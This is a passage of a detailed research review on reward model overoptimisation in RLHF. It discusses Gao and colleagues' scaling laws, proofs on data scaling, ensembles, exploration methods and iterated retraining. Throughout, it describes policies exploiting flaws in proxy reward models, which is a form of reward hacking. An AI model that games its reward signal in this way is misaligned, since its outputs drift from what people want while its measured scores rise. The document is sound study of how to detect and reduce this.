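When Leo Gao announced the paper on a forum, one reader rejected the reading of the coefficients. The reader saw no reason why the different Goodhart effects "should be so neatly seperable" into terms of a formula, but didn't work out a counterexample. Gao replied that at least part of the regressional effect separates cleanly, specifically where the proxy is the gold score plus noise that meets the conditions of the proof, but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry".

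In the power-law case, the curve rises and falls purely because of heavy-tailed noise, yet a parabola fitted to it has a positive $\beta$, which could be misread as failure on unfamiliar answers. Both kinds of optimisation used the same proxies, but $\alpha$ changes with proxy size under best-of-n and stays constant under reinforcement learning. If $\alpha$ mostly reflected the noise in a proxy, it would be expected to change with size in both, unless the slope of the proxy score happened to shift in a way that compensates. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are better treated as a good description of the curves, and the causal explanation as a hypothesis.

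Gao and colleagues draw one practical conclusion from the split, about retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy improves. Suppose developers divide a run of length $d$ into $k$ such rounds, that distances add up across rounds, and that the coefficients stay the same each time. Each round gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, so all $k$ rounds together give

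$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Retraining the proxy over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the predicted gold reward and does not change the $\alpha$ term. If $\beta$ reflects failures on unfamiliar answers and $\alpha$ reflects noise, fresh comparisons would fix those failures but would not reduce the noise. Larger proxies would also benefit less because their $\beta$ is smaller. With $d = 3$ and four rounds, the gain is 1.04 for a $\beta$ of 0.25 and 0.52 for a $\beta$ of 0.125. The predicted gain grows without limit as $k$ increases because the formula has infinite slope at the origin. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down once the rounds become short, but they did not test repeated retraining.

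### The proxy score is harder to predict

The formulas describe the gold score, which exists only in the experiment. A developer training on human comparisons sees the proxy score, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for it. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with $d$, but for best-of-n it curves slightly downward, enough that a linear fit is poor. When they fitted the gold-score formulas to the proxy score, $\beta$ was much lower than for the gold score, as expected for a curve that hardly turns down, and the coefficients again changed smoothly with proxy size. But these fits consistently underestimated the proxy score at high divergence.

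This makes the size results less useful to anyone without a gold model, because predicting the gap between proxy and gold scores requires a good formula for both.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. In the forum discussion, a reader pointed out that this can't continue as proxies grow, because once a proxy closely matches the gold model, its score can't rise without the gold score rising too. leogao guessed that the extra proxy score might come from additional exploitation during the longer training that a penalty requires, and that it would disappear once reward models became good enough.

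### Making the policy larger instead

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit flaws in the proxy sooner. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for the 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion one, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy also moved less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

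The paper offers one tentative explanation. Earlier work had shown that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that view, a larger policy is a better prior because it better models the human-written answers it trained on, but it does not optimize any harder against the reward model.

Two policy sizes a factor of five apart can't establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues list policy size among the questions that need more work. A later experiment with a different method got a different result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before it answers. Quality, as rated by a larger model, peaked near step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and about step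 320 for the 4-billion one. They located the peaks by training step, not by divergence, so a larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

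## How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons, like larger proxies, led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. It was harder to describe how much extra comparisons help, and from what point, than to describe the effect of proxy size.

### Below 2,000 comparisons

Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Their held-out loss stayed close to the chance level of 0.693, and the answers they scored highest out of 1,000 had gold scores about as good as those of answers picked at random. Past 2,000 comparisons, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

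The threshold was about the same for small and large proxies, which is odd because a larger model learns more in pretraining and so might need fewer examples to start improving. Gao and colleagues note that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup, so 2,000 comparisons is not a reliable basis for a labeling budget.

One possible cause is too few training steps. A single pass over 2,000 comparisons updates the network only a few times, and any proxy may need some minimum number of updates before it learns to score. To test this, the team trained proxies for four passes over 2,000 comparisons, which takes as many steps as one pass over 8,000. The losses below are averages over proxy sizes.

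| Training | Held-out loss | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,000 comparisons | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| Four passes over 2,000 comparisons | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| One pass over 8,000 comparisons | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The three extra passes barely lowered the loss and left the gold score unchanged, while four times as many distinct comparisons improved on chance by more than five times as much. So the proxies lacked information that extra training steps could not supply. Even the best of these losses, 0.655, is poor, since it means that a proxy typically gave the right answer a probability of 0.52. The team chose 2,000 and 8,000 comparisons because the sharp improvement falls between them, so we can't tell from this control whether a second pass would help at 90,000.

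### Can the held-out loss replace a law?

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the gold-score formulas followed smooth trends as reward model size changed. Their trends with the number of comparisons were much less smooth, if they were smooth at all, and Gao and colleagues offered no formula for that relationship.

They also had a simpler hypothesis, that two proxies with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether the loss came from a big network with little data or a small one with a lot. If so, a developer working with human labels, who has no gold scores but can always measure held-out loss, could use it to decide whether to spend on size or on data. The team compared losses with gold scores at best-of-1,000 across the combinations of size and data, and described the support as weak.

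Coste and colleagues varied the amount of data used to train a 44-million-parameter proxy and found a trend similar to the 2022 one, but they also found a case that goes against it. They trained five proxies of that size on identical noise-free data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. The proxy with the highest held-out loss did not overoptimise under best-of-n, while some with lower losses did. The losses differed only slightly, so this doesn't rule out a relationship between loss and overoptimisation across larger differences, especially since Gao and colleagues mostly averaged over several seeds. But a developer can't pick the most robust of several similar proxies by their losses.

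One likely reason is that held-out comparisons, like the training data, contain very few of the exceptional answers that optimisation selects, so the loss mostly measures how well a proxy ranks ordinary answers.

### A larger experiment on data alone

Aouad and colleagues studied the missing law in September 2026. Their gold model is Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and their proxies are Qwen3 base models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with a scoring layer added. The 1,000 training prompts are opening questions that users typed into LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. About a third are about coding. For each prompt, a fixed policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated 600 answers, which the team split into 300 pairs, for a full dataset of 300,000 comparisons.

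The team trained each proxy for a single pass on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, always with 300 per prompt. They then tested it on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For every proxy, they traced the gold score under best-of-n up to $n = 8{,}192$, which is about 8 nats of divergence, and recorded its peak. They measured this peak as a gain over the policy's average answer, in standard deviations of the gold score.

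Recording only the peak avoids the trouble with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by giving one number per proxy. The result is somewhat idealised, because choosing the best $n$ uses the gold scores of the test answers themselves, which nobody has in practice. If a proxy's gold score was still rising at $n = 8{,}192$, its recorded peak is too low, which would make the growth look slower at the large end.

Aouad and colleagues report that the peak grows linearly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. They had a theoretical reason to look for this relationship.

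### Where the logarithm comes from

The theorem assumes a much simpler setting than a language model's. Each answer in a large pool has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Someone picks $M$ pairs of answers before knowing the rewards or the prompt, and a label identifies the better answer in each pair.

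The starting policy knows nothing about rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. A second policy sees the labels but may move only $K$ nats away from the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues proved that, however it uses the labels, its gain over $\mu$ is at most

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two steps, one for each term inside the minimum.

**The divergence budget** sets a ceiling on the gain that does not depend on the labels. For any positive $t$, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and the best choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This limits $\alpha$ to about 1.41 in the best-of-n formula. Aouad and colleagues trace the square root to earlier work on selection bias in data analysis. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) considers analysts who look through their data before deciding which result to report. It bounds the average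 error of the reported figure by a term that grows with the square root of how much information from the data went into that choice. Picking the answer with the best score is a similar kind of selection.

The $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different answers. Because rewards are independent, the labels give no information about an answer that appears in no pair, so its expected reward stays at $\mu$. Any gain must therefore come from answers that are relevant to the prompt and appear in some pair. There are on average at most $2pM$ of these.

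Let $Z$ be the largest lead over $\mu$ among them, or zero if none is above $\mu$. The policy can't gain more than the average of $Z$. Since $Z$ is either zero or the lead of one particular answer, $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i - \mu)}$ over all of them, where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. For a normal distribution each term in the sum averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

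The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality). Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the expression from the first step with $\ln(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, and the same choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. Both ceilings hold, so the lower one is the limit.

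In this world, $M$ comparisons correspond to $\ln(1+2pM)$ nats of divergence. With an illustrative $p = 0.005$, 600 comparisons give $\ln 7$, or 1.95 nats, about what best-of-18 uses, and 300,000 give 8.0 nats, roughly what best-of-8,000 uses. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, arguing that a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, this means letting $n$ grow roughly in proportion to $M$. They report fits for the height of the peak but not its location, so the advice about the budget rests on the theorem.

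### How tight is the bound?

An upper bound could be far above anything achievable, so Aouad and colleagues also constructed a procedure that comes close to it. The procedure picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compares every pair, which gives their complete ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, it can rank 774 answers. The policy then draws as many of the relevant ones as its budget allows and returns the best. When both the budget and the data are large, its gain grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. This lower bound is within a factor of about 1.4 of the upper bound because $\ln\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\ln M$.

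The 300,000 comparisons rank only 774 answers because the theorem requires all pairs to be fixed in advance. A knockout tournament with 300,000 matches would find the best of 300,001 answers, but its later pairs depend on earlier results.

One limit of this simple world as an explanation of reward models is that overoptimisation doesn't happen in it. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the labels, so the average proxy score of the selected answers always equals their average gold score. Optimising beyond $\ln(1+2pM)$ nats neither raises nor lowers the gold score, whereas the measured curves of real proxies turn down.

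The assumption that rewards are independent is a more serious problem. The experiment tests proxies on new prompts, with answers that appear in none of the training comparisons. Taken literally, the theorem's second step implies that the gain on such answers is zero. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a stylised measure of how well comparisons generalise across prompts, but real reward models generalise because similar answers have similar quality, and the theorem does not account for similarity. Suppose quality depended only on length. A few hundred comparisons would show whether longer answers are better, and a proxy could then rank millions of answers that nobody had compared, with only $K$ limiting the gain. So $\ln(1+2pM)$ is not an upper limit for real reward models. The theorem suggests a curve worth trying, but the case for the law depends on the measurements.

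### How well does the curve fit?

The curve is very flat.

| Comparisons (M) | ln M | √(ln M) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.40 | 2.53 |
| 6,000 | 8.70 | 2.95 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 3.32 |
| 300,000 | 12.61 | 3.55 |

A 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by 40%. The gold gain didn't necessarily rise by 40%, because Aouad and colleagues fitted the peaks with $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$, where both $a$ and $b$ were free to vary. The theorem alone doesn't determine the increase either. Over the same range, $\sqrt{\ln(1+2pM)}$ grows by 37% if $p$ is 1 and doubles if $p$ is 0.005, and nobody has measured $p$.

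For each setting they fitted ten proxies, at values of $M$ spaced evenly in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, and compared four candidate curves, each with two free constants. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the peaks that a curve accounts for, for four of the ten settings.

| Proxy, labels and method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noise-free, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
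| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noise-free, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The $R^2$ for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ is 0.95 to 0.99 across all ten settings. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ clearly does not fit. The study's most secure finding is that returns to data diminish fast, at least in this setup.

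The evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over a plain logarithm is much weaker. Statistical tests could not distinguish the two with the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, and the plain logarithm fitted slightly better with noisy labels. $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better, at the usual 5% level, only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels.

The two curves are hard to tell apart. If both pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ in between by more than about 4% of the total rise. Extended to 30 million comparisons, a hundred times the largest dataset in the study, they predict gains that differ by only 10%. The difference hardly matters for planning a labeling budget, but it matters for the theory because the theorem predicts the square root.

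A high $R^2$ from ten points can also hide a threshold below which more comparisons bring no gain. Even spacing in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ puts about three of the ten proxies at 2,000 comparisons or fewer, where the 2022 proxies had learned nothing. If the gain were exactly zero at the first three points and then rose in a straight line, fitting one straight line to all ten would still give an $R^2$ of 0.96, as good as several of the real fits. The 0.992 for the 0.6-billion proxy is evidence against such a threshold, but the 0.97 for the 4-billion proxy is consistent with one.

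### What changed with noisy labels

Aouad and colleagues repeated the runs for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter proxies with 33.6% of the labels changed by noise. They sampled the noisy labels once, kept them fixed, and left everything else the same, including the starting weights, the order of the comparisons and the test answers. The peaks still followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, but less closely, with an $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.963.

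The theorem also covers noisy comparisons. The upper bound stays the same, since noise can't add information. For the lower bound, the procedure again compares every pair among a fixed set of answers, but now ranks the answers by the share of comparisons they win. Suppose the noise is as large as the spread of the rewards, so a lead of one standard deviation wins 73% of the time. Among 774 answers, one that is three standard deviations above the mean would win about 93% of its 773 comparisons, and one that is two above would win about 84%. The standard error on the 93% is about one percentage point, so counting wins easily separates the two answers.

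The estimate in the proof is far cruder. At this noise level, it guarantees a loss of less than one standard deviation only when there are about $10^{35}$ answers to rank. For smaller sets, the theorem relies on a weaker argument in which the policy draws two answers and follows a single label. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the fit is looser because noise needs more comparisons to average out before the predicted growth appears. That's plausible, but the theorem doesn't give a useful estimate of how many more, and the runs stop at 300,000 comparisons.

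### More prompts and more updates

Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset has 2 prompts and the largest has 1,000. They also updated the proxy once for every 600 comparisons, so the number of updates rose from 1 to 500. Comparisons, prompts and updates all grew by a factor of 500, and any of them could have caused the improvement.

A wider variety of prompts is a plausible explanation for the gain from more comparisons. Around a third of the training and test prompts concern coding. If the first two training prompts are like a random draw, there is a 46% chance that neither concerns coding, and a proxy trained only on those two would be tested on coding without having seen any. By 100 prompts, that problem is gone. A dataset of 30,000 comparisons could have 100 prompts with 300 pairs each or 1,000 prompts with 30 pairs each.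 The study used only 300 pairs per prompt, so its results don't show whether a developer should buy more comparisons per prompt or more prompts.

The number of training updates could also help explain the curve. The ten proxies of a given size share their starting weights, data order and constant learning rate, so they amount to snapshots of one training run. The proxy for 4,800 comparisons is the full run's model after eight updates. Half of the ten proxies had received about a dozen updates or fewer, so their part of the curve may partly reflect how a network behaves at the start of training, when a randomly initialised scoring layer is still settling.

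The repeated-data control of Gao and colleagues is some evidence that the number of distinct comparisons matters more than the number of training steps. But it used a different setup and covered only 2,000 to 8,000 comparisons, and the 2026 study has no similar control. One would be easy to run, for instance by training one reward model for ten passes over 30,000 comparisons and another for a single pass over 300,000.

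### Scores that are not normal

The $\sqrt{2\ln(\cdot)}$ in the theorem comes from the upper tail of the normal distribution, which determines how far the best of many draws is above the average. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold scores of all 8,192 answers to four test prompts, which they chose without looking at the scores. None of the four distributions was normal, and all had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones (skewness from −0.75 to −0.22). The prompt asking for motivational story topics deviated most from normal.

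Aouad and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, since the law fits even though an assumption behind it fails. That is a fair reading of the fit, but the failed assumption weakens the explanation. With a shorter upper tail, the best of many answers should exceed the average by less than the normal formula predicts. $\sqrt{\ln M}$ may fit because almost any slowly flattening curve would.

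### The policy never trained

The second method in the study, tilting, imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty without running it. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\lambda \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the answer's proxy score and $\lambda$ sets how hard to optimise. Aouad and colleagues applied these weights to the 8,192 answers they already had for each test prompt and computed the weighted average gold score. The results were nearly identical to those of best-of-n, which isn't very surprising because both methods use the same answers and the same proxy.

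Neither method can produce an answer that the starting policy did not write in 8,192 attempts, but reinforcement learning can. It is an open question whether the peak still grows with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when a policy learns from the proxy. Aouad and colleagues leave that question and human labels to future work.

### Choosing which answers to compare

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, did train the policy. The simulated labeler was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with labels drawn from Bradley–Terry probabilities. The policy and the proxies started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The study used up to 200,000 comparisons, each on a different prompt, so here too more comparisons meant more prompts. It measured win rate, the average probability that the labeler prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's,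 on 1,000 new prompts.

They compared four ways of collecting the comparisons.

- Offline: the starting policy writes all the pairs, then the proxy trains on them, then the policy trains against the proxy. This is closest to the design of Gao and colleagues.
- Periodic: after every 25,600 comparisons, the proxy and the policy train again from scratch on all the data so far, and the new policy writes the next pairs.
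- Online: the proxy and the policy both update after every 64 comparisons.
- Information-directed: the same as online, but the algorithm also picks which two answers to compare.

For the last of these, the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt. The proxy has 100 small networks attached to it, and each gives a probability that one answer beats another. The algorithm sends the labeler the pair on which these probabilities vary most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment on water intake was positive or negative, it would choose to compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive." with "Positive sentiment.", because a label for the first pair is more informative.

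The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training with 200,000. Part of this gain comes from choosing the pairs and part from collecting them as the policy improves, since the periodic and online methods also did much better than the offline one. This agrees in direction with Gao and colleagues' prediction that retraining on fresh comparisons would help. It also shows a limit of any law that depends only on $M$. Aouad and colleagues' theorem assumes that the pairs are fixed beforehand, and their experiment drew all of them from one unchanging policy.

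Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after $n$ comparisons with a different curve:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of comparisons at which the trained policy ties with the starting one, and $b$ sets how quickly the win rate approaches 100%. With invented values of $a = 2{,}000$ and $b = 0.1$, the win rate is 60% at 20,000 comparisons and 68% at 200,000. Each further tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining gap to 100%.

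This curve can't be compared directly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, because a win rate can't exceed 100% and so has to flatten, whereas a gold score needn't. The Bradley–Terry formula makes them comparable by converting the win rate back into a lead in reward. Ignoring differences between prompts, the lead at high win rates is close to $b\ln n$ plus a constant. That is the plain logarithm, which Aouad and colleagues could not rule out for their smallest proxy. Asghari and colleagues report no test of their curve against others, so this doesn't settle which form is right.

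They do extrapolate from it, projecting that a million comparisons under their method would match a billion under offline training. A billion is 5,000 times as many comparisons as the largest run in the study used. For the advantage to grow from tenfold at 20,000 comparisons to a thousandfold at a million, the fitted $b$ for their method has to be about twice that for offline training, and a small error in either exponent would change the projection greatly. The tenfold saving comes from runs they carried out, so it doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

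## Do the trends reappear with other models and tasks?

Gao and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-3 models and one family of prompts, and wrote that confirming the results in other settings would be extremely valuable. Four later teams built gold-model experiments from public models. Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 design, adding noisy labels and groups of proxies. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, looked for a way to use such groups with less computation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the proxy on fresh labels as the policy changed. Raychev and colleagues used proxies that write a verdict on two answers instead of scoring each one. They trained the policy by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts it directly from comparisons.

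| Study | Gold model | Proxies | Policy | Task | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B | 3M to 3B | 1.2B, 6B | InstructGPT prompts | Best-of-n, PPO |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B | 7M, 44M, 1.3B | 1.4B | Alpaca instructions | Best-of-n, PPO |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 6.7B | 1.3B | 1.3B | Alpaca instructions | PPO |
| Wolf and colleagues | 7B | 70M, 160M | 410M | Alpaca instructions | PPO, four rounds |
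| Raychev and colleagues | 32B | 0.6B to 14B | 0.6B to 8B | Short stories | DPO on fresh answers |

These four studies are not independent replications, because three of the teams used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, and the teams of Coste and Wolf used the same gold model. Agreement among those three is weak evidence that the trends hold on other tasks. The story-writing study uses a different task, but it also uses a different kind of reward model and a different optimisation method, so a different result there could have several causes.

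### Open models give the same curves

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences, which they took from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for research on learning from feedback. The proxies came from Pythia, a family of open language models. The team replaced each model's output layer with a scoring layer, which reduced the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 44-million-parameter proxy. The 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, the gold model labeled the pairs, and the team trained each proxy on the labeled pairs for five passes.

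The team made two versions of the dataset, one with noise-free labels and one with 25% of the labels flipped at random. They chose that rate because human annotators in earlier studies agreed on only 60–75% of comparisons.

The main trends reappeared. When the team varied proxy size and the amount of data under best-of-n, gold scores followed a pattern similar to the 2022 one. Under PPO, where they varied only the data, the gold score again rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The team call this a qualitative reproduction. Their results support the direction of the size effect over about seven and a half doublings of proxy size, but the team did not fit the 2022 formulas to their curves, so they didn't test the finding that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with the logarithm of proxy size.

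Unlike Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation under best-of-n difficult to observe with noise-free labels, so they used the flipped labels for the reproduction. They attributed the difficulty to their limited number of samples, but that can only be a small part of the explanation, because their 12,500 samples per prompt reach $d = 2.9$ and the 60,000 of Gao and colleagues reach only 3.2. The models, the prompts and the number of training passes also differed, and they did not isolate which of these mattered.

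There is a simple reason why flipped labels should make overoptimisation worse. A noise-free label on an evenly matched pair carries one bit of information. If a quarter of labels are wrong, each carries at most

$$1 + 0.25\log_2 0.25 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

By this measure, 46,000 noisy labels are equivalent to at most about 8,700 clean ones, and the 2022 experiments showed that proxies trained on less data overoptimise more. This suggests that experiments with noise-free labels, including the original, understate how soon a reward model trained on the same number of human labels would fail.

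The PPO curves also need care because their horizontal axis can't be compared with that of the best-of-n plots, and it may not be comparable with other papers' PPO plots either. Coste and colleagues estimated divergence as the average of $\tfrac12(\ln \pi/\pi_0)^2$, which is close to the KL divergence only while the two policies are similar. Their plots run to 150 on this scale. If they applied the formula to whole answers, 150 corresponds to a true divergence of at most $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17 nats, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares.

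Ahmed and colleagues added a smaller replication with OPT, another open model family. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy of the same size, and used a 6.7-billion-parameter model for the gold scores. Averaged over three seeds, the gold score rose and then fell. They confirmed that overoptimisation happens in another model family, but with only one proxy size they could not show how it scales with proxy size.

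### What ensembles add to size

A larger reward model needs a larger pretrained language model to start from, and pretraining is expensive. Coste and colleagues wanted a cheaper remedy. They took five proxies that differed only in random seed and combined their scores in one of three ways:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five (worst-case optimisation)
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores (uncertainty-weighted optimisation)

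In an invented example, three proxies score answer A at 1.0, 1.2 and 4.0, and answer B at 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8. A has the higher mean, 2.07 to 1.70, but only because of one proxy. B has the higher minimum, 1.6 to 1.0, and the higher uncertainty-weighted score, 1.70 to 1.13 with a penalty weight of 0.5. A policy optimised against the mean can still exploit a flaw in a single proxy, but it would gain much less from doing so under the other two rules.

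For 44-million-parameter proxies under best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with noise-free labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single proxy. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble mean still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it altogether. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. That fits the 2022 finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to prevent the later fall in gold score also prevents some of the earlier rise.

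With noisy labels, the variance among the five proxies grew about 2.5-fold during PPO against their mean, so the policy was moving towards answers that the proxies disagreed about. The variance penalty limited this growth to about 20%.

The scaling question is whether ensembles merely make up for small proxies, in which case their advantage should disappear as proxies grow. Coste and colleagues describe the two gains as orthogonal, meaning that a developer can have both. They also report how often the final answer from an uncertainty-weighted ensemble had a higher gold score than the final answer from a single proxy of the same size, with 25% of labels flipped:

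| Proxy size | Best-of-12,500 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7M | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44M | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3B | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The advantage did not shrink, and under best-of-n it was largest for the 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, which is nearly as large as the policy. The PPO figures have standard deviations of three to four percentage points, so the differences between proxy sizes may be due to chance. Policies improved more slowly against the largest proxy, so they were trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps, compared with 3,000 for the others.

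Five full reward models take a lot of memory during reinforcement learning. Ahmed and colleagues trained one network with three scoring layers on top and used the lowest of the three scores. The gold scores were similar to those reached with three separate reward models, and the network needed one pass over the data, while the separate models had three.

In both versions, the members of an ensemble start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake without their scores disagreeing. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work that found ensembles help more when each member has its own pretraining run. An ensemble also doesn't protect against mistakes that the gold model shares. Coste and colleagues print sample answers to a prompt asking for the airport closest to Seattle. Optimizing against a single proxy with PPO produced a long answer that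 repeatedly called the airport a major hub. Coste and colleagues judge the cautious ensembles' answers to be strong, but the ones that name Seattle-Tacoma put it 10.7, 17.6, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away, when the real distance is about 14 miles.

### Retraining the proxy on fresh labels

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning predicts that retraining the proxy over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and the distances from each round sum to $d$.

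Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds. In each one, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice and the gold model labeled the pairs of answers. They then trained a proxy on the labels and trained the policy against that proxy for 6,000 PPO steps. The smaller proxy started from the checkpoint that Coste and colleagues used for their 44-million-parameter proxies, though Wolf and colleagues list its size as 70 million parameters. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

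They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next. A proxy could train on all the comparisons so far, on the latest 1,000, or on a sample of constant size from every round. The policy could start each round from the original model, from the previous round's policy, or from a blend of the two.

The best combination trained the proxy on all the data so far and reset the policy to the original model each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to negative values beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The improvements flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

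Flattening alone doesn't contradict the formula. With a fixed total distance, the second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. But Wolf and colleagues fixed the number of steps in each round, not the total distance, and they got their best results by returning the policy to its starting point each round, which the formula doesn't describe. Distances then don't accumulate across rounds, so all the improvement between rounds has to come from a better proxy. This means that $\alpha$ or $\beta$ changes between rounds, so the first assumption fails, though in the developer's favour. Such a change would be expected if $\beta$ reflects failures on unfamiliar answers, because each round of comparisons covers answers that optimisation has recently reached.

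Continuing from the previous policy matches the formula most closely, and it gave the worst results with constant-size samples of the data. The policy overoptimised in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the heavy optimisation, which had made the policy's answers too alike for further training to change much.

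This was not a fair test of the formula. Under its assumptions, a round of length $\delta$ always earns

$$\delta\,(\alpha - \beta\ln\delta)$$

which is positive only while $\delta$ is below $e^{\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the invented values used earlier for this formula, the limit is 7.4, or 55 nats. A longer round loses gold score, and so does every repetition of it. If rounds of 6,000 steps went beyond the limit, the formula would also predict that continuing from the previous policy fails. To test the predicted gain, someone would have to end each round before its peak and then vary the number of rounds. The online method of Asghari and colleagues, with its short updates, came closer to this and did much better than offline training.

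The dataset also grew between rounds, which makes the result harder to interpret. The first proxy trained on 1,000 comparisons, and the 2022 proxies had learned almost nothing from so few. By the fourth round, the best variant had 4,000. Variants that kept the training set at a constant size also improved on the first round, so fresh comparisons helped even when the total didn't grow. They improved less than the variant with all the data, so quantity helped too. No run gave the proxy all 4,000 comparisons at once from the original policy, so it is unclear how much of the total gain needed repeated collection.

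Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after standardizing both to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In every round the discrepancy grew again at high divergence, fastest in the first. They argue that the measure catches problems in the highest scores that averages hide. It can also miss problems, because it compares the overall distributions and not the two scores for each answer. If the scores are distributed symmetrically, a proxy that ranks every answer in reverse order can have the same distribution as the gold model, and so a discrepancy of zero.

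The larger proxy consistently reached higher gold scores than the smaller one. Size helped most in the variants that combined the proxies from all rounds by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. With the larger proxy, these variants scored almost as high as the variant that trained on all the data. This agrees with the 2022 trend, although the larger proxy is only slightly more than twice the size of the smaller one.

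### Judges that write a verdict

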